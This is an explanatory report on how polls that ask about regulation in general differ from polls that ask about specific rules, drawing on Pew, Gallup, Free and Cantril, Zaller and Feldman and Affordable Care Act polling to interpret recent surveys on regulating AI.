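# General attitudes to regulation and support for specific AI rules: what the polls measure and what they predict

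## Two ways of measuring what people think about regulation

Pollsters use two kinds of question to measure what people think about regulation, meaning the rules that governments impose on companies and other organisations. A general question is about regulation as a whole, or the regulation of an entire industry, and doesn't name a rule. A specific question is about one stated rule, such as a requirement that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test a model for safety before releasing it. For decades, Americans have been less favourable towards regulation when answering general questions than when answering specific ones.

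In February 2012 the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation in Washington, asked Americans about regulation in general and in five specific areas. *Views of Government Regulation* (Pew Research Center, 2012) reports that 52% said government regulation of business usually does more harm than good, while 40% thought it necessary to protect the public interest. For each of the five areas, Pew asked whether the federal government should strengthen, reduce or leave alone its regulations, and few people wanted them reduced in any area. Shapiro (2012) lists the "reduce" figures together in *What Does It Mean that the Public Overwhelmingly Supports Specific Types of Regulation*, a commentary for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation.

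| Area of regulation | Strengthen | Keep as it is | Reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food production and packaging | 53% | 36% | 7% |
| Environmental protection | 50% | 29% | 17% |
| Car safety and efficiency | 45% | 42% | 9% |
| Workplace health and safety | 41% | 45% | 10% |
| Prescription drugs | 39% | 33% | 20% |

The share of people who wanted to strengthen the rules or keep them as they were ranged from 72% for prescription drugs to 89% for food. Much of this support came from people who were content with the existing rules, and food was the only area where a majority wanted stronger ones. Pew had found much the same views of these areas in July 1995. The general and specific answers don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can believe that regulation does more harm than good and still want meat plants inspected.

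The tension was sharpest among Republicans, 76% of whom called regulation harmful. Only 28% of them wanted stronger environmental rules, compared with 63% of Democrats. Yet far more Republicans would strengthen or keep the rules in such areas than reduce them.

When Pew asked about types of business, 43% saw too little regulation of large corporations and 31% too much, but 49% saw too much regulation of small businesses and 21% too little. Asking about a specific subject did not always produce support for regulation, either. A majority (59%) thought companies had no justification for targeting advertisements with data from people's email, searches and social networks, but 56% said the government should not get more involved in how internet companies handle privacy. Even among those who objected to the practice, 49% wanted no larger government role and 45% wanted one. The privacy questions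 were the closest in the 2012 survey to a question about AI, and the answers show that people can share a complaint about a technology without wanting the government to act on it.

### Free and Cantril's two scales

Political scientists describe the pattern by distinguishing symbolic from operational opinion. Symbolic opinion is how people respond to a broad label or principle, such as "conservative", "big government" or "regulation". Operational opinion is what people want government to do on particular policies. General questions mostly measure symbolic opinion, and specific questions mostly measure operational opinion. This match is only approximate, because a question that names an industry already brings something concrete to mind, as Pew's contrast between large and small businesses suggests.

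The distinction goes back to the pollsters Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril, whose book *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (1967) drew on surveys that Gallup carried out in 1964. They built two scales. The operational scale consisted mostly of questions about federal funding for social programmes. The ideological scale covered a range of broadly conservative beliefs and corresponds to what later writers call symbolic opinion.

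Barry Link, who reviewed the book in Mayday Bookstore's *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (2017), gives two items that show how the scales could diverge. On the first, 75% of respondents agreed that the federal government had a responsibility to reduce unemployment, and 18% disagreed. On the second, 76% agreed that anyone fit to work can get a job and make a living if they want to, and 21% disagreed. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them must have agreed with both. On another item, 66% agreed that the relief rolls were full of "chiselers" and people who did not want to work.

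On the operational scale, liberals made up 74% of people who called themselves working class, 57% of the middle class and 40% of the propertied class. Weighted by class size, that is about 65% of everyone who named a class. Free (1971), in *Political Beliefs and Public Opinion*, classified most Americans as ideologically conservative but operationally liberal.

Fewer people were split than those totals might suggest. Free and Cantril found that 23% of people nationally combined conservative principles with liberal demands. The share was 28% among people with only a grade school education, 30% among the very poor and 41% in the southern states that had voted for the Republican Barry Goldwater in 1964. Free and Cantril called the national discrepancy "almost schizoid", but two national majorities can conflict even when only a minority of people clearly belong to both camps.

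The scales had weaknesses. Free and Cantril reported that they could find no coherent liberal doctrine that the public commonly accepted, so the ideological statements that Link reproduces all run in a conservative direction. A respondent who tends to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would therefore be classed as a conservative. The operational questions were mostly about federal money, which makes them better evidence about welfare spending than about rules for companies.

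Free later used the finding as a campaign adviser. In *How the President can Win Both the Nomination and the Election*, a memo to the Vice President, Free (1975) recommended that Gerald Ford run as a conservative and link his restraint on spending to lower taxes, because most of "our schizophrenic public" objected to taxes but not to spending. He also suggested tighter enforcement of the antitrust laws, which he thought could become an appealing form of consumer protection. He evidently thought Ford could run against big government while promising to police big companies.

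### Ellis and Stimson's conflicted conservatives

Free and Cantril had measured opinion only in the year of a Democratic landslide. The political scientists Christopher Ellis and James Stimson examined whether the split had lasted, and concluded in *Ideology in America* (2012) that both sides of it were durable and were not artifacts of particular surveys.

To measure operational opinion, they collected some 7,000 survey questions, dating back to 1956, on whether government should do more, less or the same in many policy areas. Liberal answers were more common on average, and in nearly every year, according to a summary quoted in Political Wire's *Many Conservatives Are Actually Liberals* (2014).

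Symbolic opinion took more reconstruction. *Symbolic ideology in the American electorate* (Ellis and Stimson, 2009) uses more than 1,700 surveys from the 40 years or so before the study that asked people whether they were liberal or conservative, but for 1936 to 1967 Ellis and Stimson found 78 instances of such questions, in five formats. Pollsters had asked people what they called themselves, whether the government should go more to the left or the right, which type of man they wanted as president, which of two imaginary parties they would join, or whether the next administration should be more liberal than the last. Ellis and Stimson dropped the questions about administrations, which concerned different presidents and offered different sets of answers. They used a statistical procedure to extract the movement that the other four formats had in common, and joined the result to the modern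 surveys to make one series from 1937 to 2006.

They concede that the early evidence requires some trust, since Gallup's samples in the 1930s were not the random samples of later polling. The results still consistently favour the conservative label. In May 1936 Gallup asked people which party they would join if the only two were a Conservative and a Liberal one, and 53% chose the Conservative. Franklin Roosevelt, who called his programme liberal, won re-election by a landslide that autumn. The liberal label lost more ground in the mid-1960s and did not recover it. In modern surveys, nearly twice as many people choose "conservative" as "liberal".

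Ellis and Stimson (2012) use the term "conflicted conservatives" for people who call themselves conservative but hold liberal views on policy. Their chapter *Conflicted Conservatism* reports that roughly one in three self-described conservatives holds liberal views on both economic and cultural matters. These people nearly always outnumber "constrained" conservatives, whose views are conservative on both. Ellis and Stimson also describe a group of moral conservatives, and The Monkey Cage's *The Multiple Meanings of "Conservative"* (2010) explains that many Americans understand the word partly in its religious sense.

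On Ellis and Stimson's measures, almost nobody combined the liberal label with conservative views. They infer that something about the conservative label itself must attract people who want liberal policies, because if people simply did not know what the words meant, they should make mistakes about equally in both directions.

Other researchers have found a less stark asymmetry. In *Ideological Labels in America*, Claassen, Tucker and Smith asked people for their position on each of 14 issues and the label they would give that position. They counted over 30% of Americans as conflicted conservatives, most often on education and welfare spending, and 20% as conflicted liberals. They cite another study, with different measures, that found slightly more conflicted liberals (13%) than conflicted conservatives (10%). The argument from asymmetry therefore depends on the measures used, although Claassen,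 Tucker and Smith still found clearly more conflicted conservatives.

A deeper objection is that some of these people may not be in conflict. If views on economics and views on culture are largely separate, a person who is liberal on the first and conservative on the second can call herself conservative because culture matters more to her. Claassen and colleagues point out that Ellis and Stimson's own estimates of how closely the two are related differ widely, with a correlation of 0.80 in one chapter and 0.20 in another. The objection applies less to conflicted conservatives who are liberal on both. Researchers still use the category, and *Political Ideology and American Attitudes Toward Police Reform* (Reid, Brown and Blount-Hill, 2025) applies it to opinion about policing.

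### The general question since 2012

Ideological labels cover far more than regulation. Gallup has the longest regular measure of how Americans feel about regulation in particular, taken every year since 2001. It asks whether government regulates business and industry too much, too little or about as much as it should. Other pollsters have borrowed Pew's wording, which dates from 1994 and has people choose between "necessary to protect the public interest" and "more harm than good". The table compares the two questions.

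| Year | Necessary | More harm than good | Too much (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| 2012 | 40% | 52% | 47% |
| 2013 | 44% | 52% | 48% |
| 2014 | 47% | 50% | – |
| 2017 | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 2024 | almost 60% | 40% | 42% |

Another pollster used Pew's wording in 2013 and 2014, and the Public Affairs Council's *The Relationship Between Trust and Views on Regulation* reports the answers. The 2017 figures come from a column in Forbes, and Gallup's early results are in Gallup (2013).

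When Pew asked the general question in February 2012, answers were close to their most hostile to regulation. Eleven months earlier the public had been almost evenly divided, and by 2024 the balance had reversed. Gallup's figures have moved less. The share who say there is too much regulation was 46% in 2022, 44% in 2023 and 42% in 2024, and it has never been above 50%.

"Too much" has usually been the most popular of Gallup's three answers. In 2023, 44% chose it, against 25% for too little and 31% for the right amount. But the people who want less regulation are outnumbered by everyone else. In 2024, some 55% said there was too little or about the right amount. This suggests a public that is divided over regulation but not hostile to it. The 2012 figure of 52% for "too much" was unusually unfavourable and doesn't represent a settled American view.

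People respond less favorably to broader labels. More people tell Gallup that the federal government has too much power, or does too much that should be left to individuals and businesses, than that it regulates business too much. About a quarter of those who think the government has too much power also think it regulates business about the right amount or too little.

Republicans and Democrats answer the general questions very differently. In September 2024, 69% of Republicans and people leaning Republican saw too much regulation and 10% too little. Among Democrats and their leaners, 13% saw too much and 44% too little. The Republican share seeing too much regulation also changes with the president. It rose under Barack Obama, fell during Donald Trump's first term and rose again under Joe Biden, while the Democratic share stayed low and fairly steady. When the national share dropped after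 Obama left office, Gallup attributed the drop to Republicans. Republican opinion can also shift under a single president. The rise in Pew's "harm" figure between March 2011 and February 2012, during Obama's presidency, also came mostly from Republicans.

Democrats' answers can shift just as sharply when a question uses a broader label. Gallup's *Record-High 62% Say U.S. Government Has Too Much Power* reports that 66% of Democrats called the government too powerful in 2025, the first year of Trump's second term, up from 25% a year earlier. The Republican share fell from 75% to 58%. Over the same year, Democrats' answers to Gallup's question about whether the government is doing too much barely changed. Some general questions therefore measure people's views of whoever is in office as well as any settled principles about government, and the exact wording determines how much of each.

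### What a poll on AI would have to ask

To find the same split over AI, a pollster would need to ask the same people both kinds of question. The general question could borrow Pew's wording and ask whether government regulation of AI is necessary to protect the public or does more harm than good. The specific questions would each state a rule for developers of the most capable models, on a subject such as safety testing, disclosure, review before release or legal liability. Separate polls can yield only two national totals, which are a poor guide to how many people are themselves divided, as Free and Cantril's 23% illustrates. Because answering one question can affect answers to the next, half the sample should get the general question first and half the specific ones.

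The poll would also need a question about regulating business in general, because people who still distrust regulation could make an exception for AI. In August 2025, YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025) asked whether 42 industries should be more or less regulated, with each respondent judging 21 of them, and 71% wanted more regulation of AI. That question covers one industry and names no specific rules, so someone who tells Gallup that business is over-regulated could consistently want more regulation of AI. A better starting point is the design that the Institute for Governance and Civics (2026), at Florida State University, used in December 2025. It asked 1,533 adults whether federal influence over the economy as a whole, and over four sectors, one of them technology and social media, was too great, too small or about right. A survey that added AI as a sector, followed by a few specific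 rules, could show whether opinion changes between the economy and the industry or between the industry and the rule.

Comparisons between AI polls and Pew's 2012 figures are fairest when they count only the respondents who wanted regulation strengthened, between 39% and 53%. Another 29% to 45% chose to keep existing rules as they were, and they account for much of the support for specific regulation. Many of the AI rules that pollsters describe are still proposals, so there is nothing to keep. Someone content with the present situation might defend existing food rules and oppose a new AI rule for the same reason.

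Republican views of business regulation have shifted with each change of president since Obama, so AI questions asked under one president cannot show whether support for AI rules would hold under a president of the other party.

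## Why general and specific answers differ

Someone who dislikes "regulation" but approves of food inspection may be torn, confused or consistent. There are five main explanations for this gap between general and specific answers. Two concern the ideas a question brings to mind. One of these is about the language politicians use, and the other is about the passing thoughts from which people form an answer. In two others, people's preferences are consistent and only look contradictory when added up. The fifth is that polling methods create much of the gap.

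### The language politicians use

Ellis and Stimson attribute much of the split to how politicians frame their arguments. Politicians on the right tend to appeal to symbols, such as freedom or limited government, while those on the left tend to talk about programmes, such as pensions and schools. Each side emphasises what people like about it, so a listener can come to admire the right's symbols and want the left's programmes without hearing anyone point out a conflict.

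Political labels also have meanings outside politics. In *Ideology and American Political Outcomes*, Ellis and Stimson (2012) trace part of the split to people who confuse the political senses of "liberal" and "conservative" with everyday ones, such as the religious sense of "conservative". Voting data give this some support. According to The Monkey Cage, 65% of the moral conservatives backed George W. Bush in 2000, so about a third of these self-described conservatives did not vote for the conservative candidate.

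The argument about labels doesn't transfer easily to regulation, because the word has no religious or personal sense. The gap that Pew found in 2012 would therefore have to come from politicians' language. That is plausible, because most of the rise in hostile answers before that survey came from Republicans. But politicians may choose their symbols because voters already like them, so a match between speeches and polls wouldn't show whether the language or the attitudes came first.

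### Answers put together during the interview

The political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people have no settled opinion at the level of detail that pollsters ask about. What people have is a collection of "considerations", meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue over the other. Zaller and Feldman make three assumptions:

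- Most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues.
- People answer by averaging the considerations that are in their minds at that moment.
- Which considerations come to mind is partly a matter of chance, but recent thoughts are more likely to come up.

For example, suppose 40% of people's thoughts about "regulation" are favourable, compared with 80% of their thoughts about a safety test for AI models. Each person has three of these thoughts at random and answers with the majority. If *p* is the share of favourable thoughts, the chance that at least two of the three are favourable is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. Support is then 0.288 + 0.064, or about 35%, for regulation and 0.384 + 0.512, or about 90%, for the safety test.

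Everyone in this example has the same mixture of thoughts, yet the public looks deeply split. If people's thoughts on the two questions are independent, 58% will oppose regulation and favour the safety test. If a pollster asked the same people again after their thoughts had changed, about 81% would repeat their answer on the test, but only 54% on regulation.

People often answer the same survey question differently at different times. In a 1980 survey that interviewed the same people six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer to typical questions both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. To find out why, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 study that asked 457 people about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans in May, and interviewed 360 of them again in June. Half the respondents answered each question and then said what had gone through their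 minds. The other half had to discuss the ideas in the question before answering it. Between 36% and 48% of the first half showed some sign of conflicting thoughts, depending on the issue, compared with about 75% of those who discussed the ideas first.

One respondent, a teacher, was asked the same question about government spending in May and June. In May the teacher strongly favoured higher spending because schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The first answer drew on a specific concern and the second on a general one. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview, which was typical. Whether a person's remarks were consistent within one interview barely predicted whether the answer would change by the next. A pollster who asked people if they felt torn about regulation would therefore miss many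 who were.

Earlier questions can also change which considerations come to mind. Zaller and Feldman recount a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. The figure rose to 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured.

The theory failed one of its tests. If people normally answer from a few stray thoughts, making them think first should produce more reliable answers. Among well-informed people, answers followed ideology about twice as closely when they had talked first. But talking first did not make anyone's answers more stable over the month, and less-informed people who had talked first gave less stable answers. The two halves weren't strictly comparable, because only one had an easy way to decline the question. Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments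 by the psychologist Tim Wilson and colleagues, which suggest that asking people for reasons brings out arguments at the expense of feelings. If so, careful thought during a survey changes the opinion people give without necessarily making it truer.

The theory can fit almost any gap between general and specific answers if a researcher is free to assume the right mixture of thoughts, and it doesn't explain why "regulation" should evoke more objections than a safety test. Ellis and Stimson's account of political language offers one reason, so the two explanations can work together. The direct evidence for the theory comes from what respondents said about their thoughts. Remarks they made just before answering correlated at about 0.40 with their answers, and remarks they made just after correlated at about 0.70. The second figure probably reflects, in part, people justifying answers they had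 already given.

### Consistent preferences

People might also have sound reasons to favour every rule on a list but oppose the whole list. Suppose each rule brings a benefit of 10, and *n* rules together cost *n*², because companies must reconcile each new requirement with all the others. Any one rule adopted alone then has a net benefit of 9, but a list of more than 10 rules costs more than the benefits it brings.

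| Number of rules | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 120 | 144 | −24 |

Any one rule alone produces a gain of 9, but all twelve together produce a loss of 24. A person who understood this could truthfully tell a pollster both that she favours each of the twelve and that there is too much regulation.

In the example, with twelve rules in force, the last one costs 23 and brings 10, so she should want to drop any of them, and to keep dropping rules until only five remain. But Pew's 2012 survey found that most people called regulation harmful while few wanted to reduce it in any of the five areas. Perhaps people judged each area as if it stood alone, or perhaps they objected to rules in areas that Pew didn't ask about. About half saw too much regulation of small businesses, which have fewer staff to handle an accumulation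 of rules, and this gives the second explanation some support.

The same result can also occur without rising costs if people object to different rules. For example, with three voters and three rules, each voter might gain 1 from two of the rules and lose 3 from the third, with each voter losing from a different rule.

| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | All three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
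| Voter 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Voter 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Result | Wins 2–1 | Wins 2–1 | Wins 2–1 | Loses 0–3 |

Two of the three voters favour each rule, but all three reject the package, and none of them is confused. The result depends on how strongly they feel. If the losses were only 1, every voter would gain from the package. A question that offers only "favour" and "oppose" does not measure strength of feeling. This matters because legislatures often vote on a bill as a whole when pollsters have asked about its parts separately.

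### Effects of polling itself

Philip Converse argued in a 1964 essay that much of the instability in people's survey answers comes from people who have no opinion on the question. As Zaller and Feldman describe his view, these people politely choose one of the options, almost at random. Other researchers, such as Christopher Achen, replied that people have stable opinions and that vague questions make their answers fluctuate. Zaller and Feldman reject both views as general accounts. Their respondents could say a good deal about the issues, but what they said supported conflicting positions.

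Random answers can't create the gap by themselves, since they pull both results towards an even split. Answers from people without opinions matter if they lean one way, for example because agreeing is easier than objecting. Suppose 30% of a sample have no view of a proposed rule, but four in five of them say they favour it. If the other 70% divide evenly, the poll will report 59% in favour.

The number of such people depends on how easily they can decline to answer. In the 1987 study, one version of the questions explicitly let respondents say they had no interest in the issue. Among the least politically aware, 38% gave no opinion in that version, compared with 4% in the other. Among the most aware, the figures were 16% and 3%.

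In September 2025, for example, the health research and polling organisation KFF (2025) asked about tax credits under the Affordable Care Act (ACA), the health insurance law of 2010. The credits were due to expire that year, but 31% of respondents had heard nothing about them and another 30% had heard only a little. Almost everyone still answered when KFF asked whether Congress should extend the credits, and 78% said yes. The answers were not random guesses, as support had been 77% in June, when 40% had heard nothing. KFF's question explained that the credits helped people to afford their premiums, so many respondents may have been reacting to that explanation.

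Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to any statement, cannot explain Pew's 2012 result, because neither the general nor the specific questions asked people simply to agree with a statement. The choice of topics is a bigger worry. Pollsters ask about food, medicines and car safety because everyone understands them, but the benefits of regulation are also easy to see in these areas. They rarely ask about filing requirements or licence renewals. A fair comparison would choose specific rules at random from existing regulations or from the bills before a legislature.

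### Evidence that would separate the explanations

To separate the five explanations, a survey would have to ask the same people both kinds of question and interview them again some weeks later.

| Explanation | What the survey would add | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians' language | Half the sample gets a neutral phrase, such as "rules for companies", in place of "regulation" | The gap shrinks when the word disappears |
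| Thoughts that come to mind | People report their thoughts after each question | Different thoughts accompany the two questions, and people who change their thoughts change their answers |
| Costs that accumulate | People judge a rule by itself, then with many others already in force | Support for the rule falls as the list grows, and people repeat their answers later |
| Different objections | People say how strongly they feel about each rule and about the package | Opponents of the package strongly dislike at least one rule, but disagree about which |
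| Polling methods | Rules chosen at random, a clear "no opinion" option, and statements worded in both directions | Most of the gap disappears |

Some results would still be ambiguous. A long list of rules might lower support because people work out the total cost, or because the list makes them think of red tape. The second interview helps distinguish these explanations, because someone who has weighed the costs should reach the same verdict again, while someone who happened to think of red tape may not think of it next time.

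### When people prefer the principle to its application

Specific questions can get less support than general ones. Prothro and Grigg found this in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (1960), when they interviewed random samples of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with each of the five abstract statements read to them, including that democracy is the best form of government and that minorities should be free to criticise majority decisions.

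Prothro and Grigg then tested ten applications of these principles. Agreement did not reach 90% on any of them in either city. A majority gave the answer that Prothro and Grigg classed as undemocratic on four of the ten in Ann Arbor and six in Tallahassee. In both cities most people would have barred a Communist from running for mayor and let only taxpayers vote in a referendum on tax-supported projects. Better-educated voters gave more democratic answers on every item, but 75.8% of them in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee would still have restricted that referendum to taxpayers.

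The wording may have exaggerated the contrast. The democratic answer was to agree with all five abstract statements but disagree with six of the ten applications, so a tendency to say yes would raise support for the principles and lower it for those six. That can't be the whole explanation, because most people in both cities rejected a statement that the American Medical Association had a right to increase its influence by getting doctors to vote as a bloc, and the democratic answer there was to agree. Prothro and Grigg also chose two university cities, partly because educated people would be overrepresented, which should have made consensus easier to find.

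They inferred that people who would deny a Communist the right to speak were reacting to Communism, not to free speech, which the same people endorsed in general. This fits Zaller and Feldman's theory well. An abstract democratic principle brings to mind little that anyone dislikes, while a specific application brings to mind an unpopular group or an unwelcome cost. With regulation the pattern is usually reversed, because the general word makes people think of burdens and a particular rule makes them think of protection. Whether the specific version polls better or worse than the general one therefore depends on what the details bring to mind. An AI rule that imposed a visible cost on users, or involved an agency that people distrust, could poll worse than the general idea of regulating AI.

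Answers about specific cases did not always predict behaviour, either. In Tallahassee, 42.0% of respondents said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. A Black candidate had campaigned for the office a few months earlier, and white residents had not tried to obstruct him.

### The Affordable Care Act

Pollsters have asked for years about both the Affordable Care Act (ACA) and its contents, producing the fullest modern record of a gap between opinions of a whole and of its parts. The law expanded health insurance through subsidies, new marketplaces and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. It also banned insurers from refusing customers because of their medical history and required nearly everyone to have insurance or pay a fine. The ACA is a particular law, so these polls don't strictly compare a general principle with a rule, but the explanations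 for the gap between general and specific answers apply in much the same way.

The pattern appeared before the law passed. KFF Health News' *Poll* describes a CNN survey in which the bills the House and Senate had approved were unpopular, though many of their provisions were extremely popular, even among Republicans. Only 25% wanted Congress to pass something similar to those bills, and 48% wanted it to start an entirely new one. In a KFF poll from the same period, the blog Health Populi reports, hearing the details made sceptics more positive about 17 of 27 elements. Only the fine for going without insurance and the price of $871 billion over ten years made a majority more negative.

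The gap was still there in November 2016. In the *Kaiser Health Tracking Poll* (Kirzinger, Sugarman and Brodie, 2016), 43% of 1,202 adults viewed the law favourably and 45% unfavourably. The table shows the share who viewed each provision favourably.

| Provision | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults can stay on their parents' plans until 26 | 85% | 90% | 82% |
| No out-of-pocket costs for many preventive services | 83% | 89% | 77% |
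| Closing the gap in Medicare's cover for prescription drugs | 81% | 86% | 69% |
| Insurance marketplaces | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Financial help for people on low and moderate incomes | 80% | 91% | 67% |
| Option for states to expand Medicaid | 80% | 90% | 67% |
| No refusal of cover because of medical history | 69% | 75% | 63% |
| Higher Medicare payroll tax on upper incomes | 69% | 82% | 63% |
| Fines for larger employers that don't offer insurance | 60% | 83% | 45% |
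| Fines for people without insurance | 35% | 57% | 21% |

Most people supported nine of the ten provisions, and most Republicans supported eight. Yet 81% of Trump's voters viewed the law unfavourably, and half wanted to repeal all of it. About two-thirds or more of these voters liked the marketplaces, the subsidies and the expansion of Medicaid.

The fine for people without insurance is the most obvious explanation. Someone could consistently like nine parts of the law and still reject it because the tenth was intolerable. This differs slightly from the three-voter example, where each voter objects to a different rule, because about two-thirds of the public disliked the same provision. The fine can't be the whole explanation, since 57% of Democrats approved of it and Republicans also disliked the fine on employers. Costs not tied to any single provision may also have mattered, as the reaction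 to the $871 billion suggests.

KFF's choice of items also played a part, because most described a benefit without its cost. Of the items that did describe a cost, majorities supported a tax on people with upper incomes and a fine on larger employers. Only the fine that could fall on ordinary people lacked majority support. Support stayed high when KFF mentioned a less direct cost. In its *Kaiser Health Tracking Poll* (2018), KFF told respondents that protections for people with existing illnesses might have raised insurance costs for some healthy people, and 87% still called it very or somewhat important that the ban on refusing cover remain law. Only 65% had a favourable opinion of the ban when KFF asked about it in the same survey without mentioning costs. People seem more likely to support a protection when asked about losing it than when asked whether they like it.

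Some people also changed their opinion of the whole law when they heard about its parts. Kirzinger and colleagues found that 38% of those who wanted repeal in 2016 changed their minds on hearing that insurers could again turn away people with existing illnesses. Those who changed their minds made up 10% of the public. About a fifth of those who wanted to expand the law also changed their minds on hearing that federal spending would rise. KFF (2026) found that two-thirds of adults favoured Medicare-for-all, a plan to put everyone on a government insurance programme, but that support shifted once people heard competing claims from supporters and critics.

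The law's own standing then changed a great deal.

| Date | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | 46% | 40% |
| November 2013 | 33% | 49% |
| July 2014 | 37% | 53% |
| November 2016 | 43% | 45% |
| August 2017 | 52% | 39% |
| November 2018 | 53% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 66% | 33% |
| January 2026 | 58% | 41% |

Favourable opinion of the law rose ten points between November 2016 and November 2018, but opinion of its provisions did not drive the rise. Over the same period, favourable views of the Medicaid expansion slipped from 80% to 77% and of the ban on refusing cover from 69% to 65%, while those of the marketplaces went from 80% to 82%. Only the fine on employers gained much, from 60% to 69%. Relief at the end of the fine on individuals does not fully explain the rise either, because 52% already viewed the law favourably in August 2017, four months before Congress voted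 to remove that fine.

KFF's *Tracking the Public's Views on the ACA* (2026) places the most notable shift in opinion after Republicans' failed attempt to repeal the law in 2017, and since then more people have viewed it favourably than unfavourably. A threat of repeal changes what the general question brings to mind. In 2010 people were judging a new law with uncertain costs, and by 2017 they were judging whether to lose existing benefits. This reading fits Zaller and Feldman's theory, but the shift is also consistent with people learning from experience that the law worked better than they had feared.

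The Affordable Care Act became more popular even as fewer people knew about one of its best-known provisions, so its gain in support did not come from people learning what was in it. According to KFF's *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024), seven in ten adults knew in June 2010 that the law stopped insurers from refusing people because of their medical history. By February 2024 only 39% knew, although two-thirds said it was very important that this protection remain law.

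In September 2025, KFF found 64% favourable to the law and 70% favourable to its marketplaces, a gap of six points, compared with 37 points in 2016. Part of the change may come from KFF's move from telephone polling to a mostly online panel in 2022. The share giving no opinion of the law fell from 8% in November 2018 to 1% in September 2025, but even among people who gave an opinion, the favourable share rose from 57% to 65%.

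Republicans never joined the majority who view the Affordable Care Act favourably. The dip in support in January 2026, during a dispute over the expiring tax credits, came mostly from Republicans. KFF's *After 16 Years, Partisans Still View the Affordable Care Act Very Differently* (2026) reports that 61% of the public viewed the law favourably in March, including 90% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes opinion in October as still generally favourable and divided by party.

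## What general and specific questions find about AI

In November 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress surveyed 2,257 likely voters through online panels. It asked them all whether they worried more that the US government would regulate business too much or not enough, and asked the same about AI. The results are in the group's *National AI Toplines*.

| | Business: too much | Business: not enough | AI: too much | AI: not enough |
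|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 44% | 21% | 68% |
| Democrats | 27% | 65% | 20% | 71% |
| Independents | 43% | 47% | 20% | 71% |
| Republicans | 61% | 25% | 24% | 62% |

The voters split almost evenly between fearing too much and too little regulation of business, and the 45% who feared too much are close to the 42% who told Gallup in 2024 that there was too much. On AI, three times as many feared too little regulation as too much. Republicans' answers differed most between the two questions. They feared too much regulation of business by a margin of 36 points, and too little regulation of AI by a margin of 38. More Democrats feared too little regulation than too much on both questions.

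Many people gave different answers to the two questions. Among Republicans, 61% feared too much regulation of business and 62% feared too little regulation of AI, so at least 23% must have held both views. Americans were therefore still ambivalent about regulating business in late 2025, but not about regulating AI.

The order of the poll's questions and answers may have affected its results. Just before the AI question, the poll asked whether respondents trusted technology companies to prioritise safety (70% did not) and whether those companies had too much influence over AI policy (78% thought so). Both questions would have brought unpopular companies to mind. The question about regulating business came next, so any lingering effect would probably have raised support for that too and narrowed the gap. The order of the answers could have widened the gap, because the published results list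 "not enough" first for AI and "too much" first for business, and some respondents choose the first option they see. Still, these effects would have to be very large to explain a 37-point difference among Republicans, and pollsters who asked in other ways found much the same about AI.

### General questions from other pollsters

The best check comes from a University of Pennsylvania panel recruited by random sampling rather than from volunteers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Gallup's question about business regulation offers similar answers, so Republicans' responses are easy to compare. In 2024, 69% of Republicans told Gallup that there was too much regulation of business, but only 9% of Republicans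 in the Annenberg survey said the same of AI.

Annenberg had also interviewed 1,241 of these people in February and March. The share saying "too little" rose from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be chance, and the share saying "too much" stayed at 8%. On four other questions about AI, the correlations between individuals' earlier and later answers ranged from 0.55 to 0.66, so people's views of AI were moderately stable over four months. There is no such figure for the regulation question.

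When YouGov repeated its question about industries in March 2026, 79% wanted more regulation of AI, up from 71% the previous August, and AI again ranked first among the industries listed. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December. Navigator also publishes advice on political messaging, so it isn't disinterested, but its figure is lower than YouGov's. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey from the same month, in which 76% of 2,980 adults thought the government was doing too little.

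| Poll | Date | More regulation, or too little now | Less regulation, or too much now | Democrats wanting more | Republicans wanting more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress | November 2025 | 68% | 21% | 71% | 62% |
| YouGov | March 2026 | 79% | 5% | 86% | 77% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 68% | 8% | 80% | 58% |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | 66% | 12% | 74% | 61% |
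| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | October 2026 | 76% | – | 86% | 68% |

A Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October found similar support for stricter government regulation, at 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (蕃新聞, 2026). In all six polls, a majority of Republicans wanted more regulation. The polls differ by more than sampling error alone would produce, so the exact figure depends a good deal on the question.

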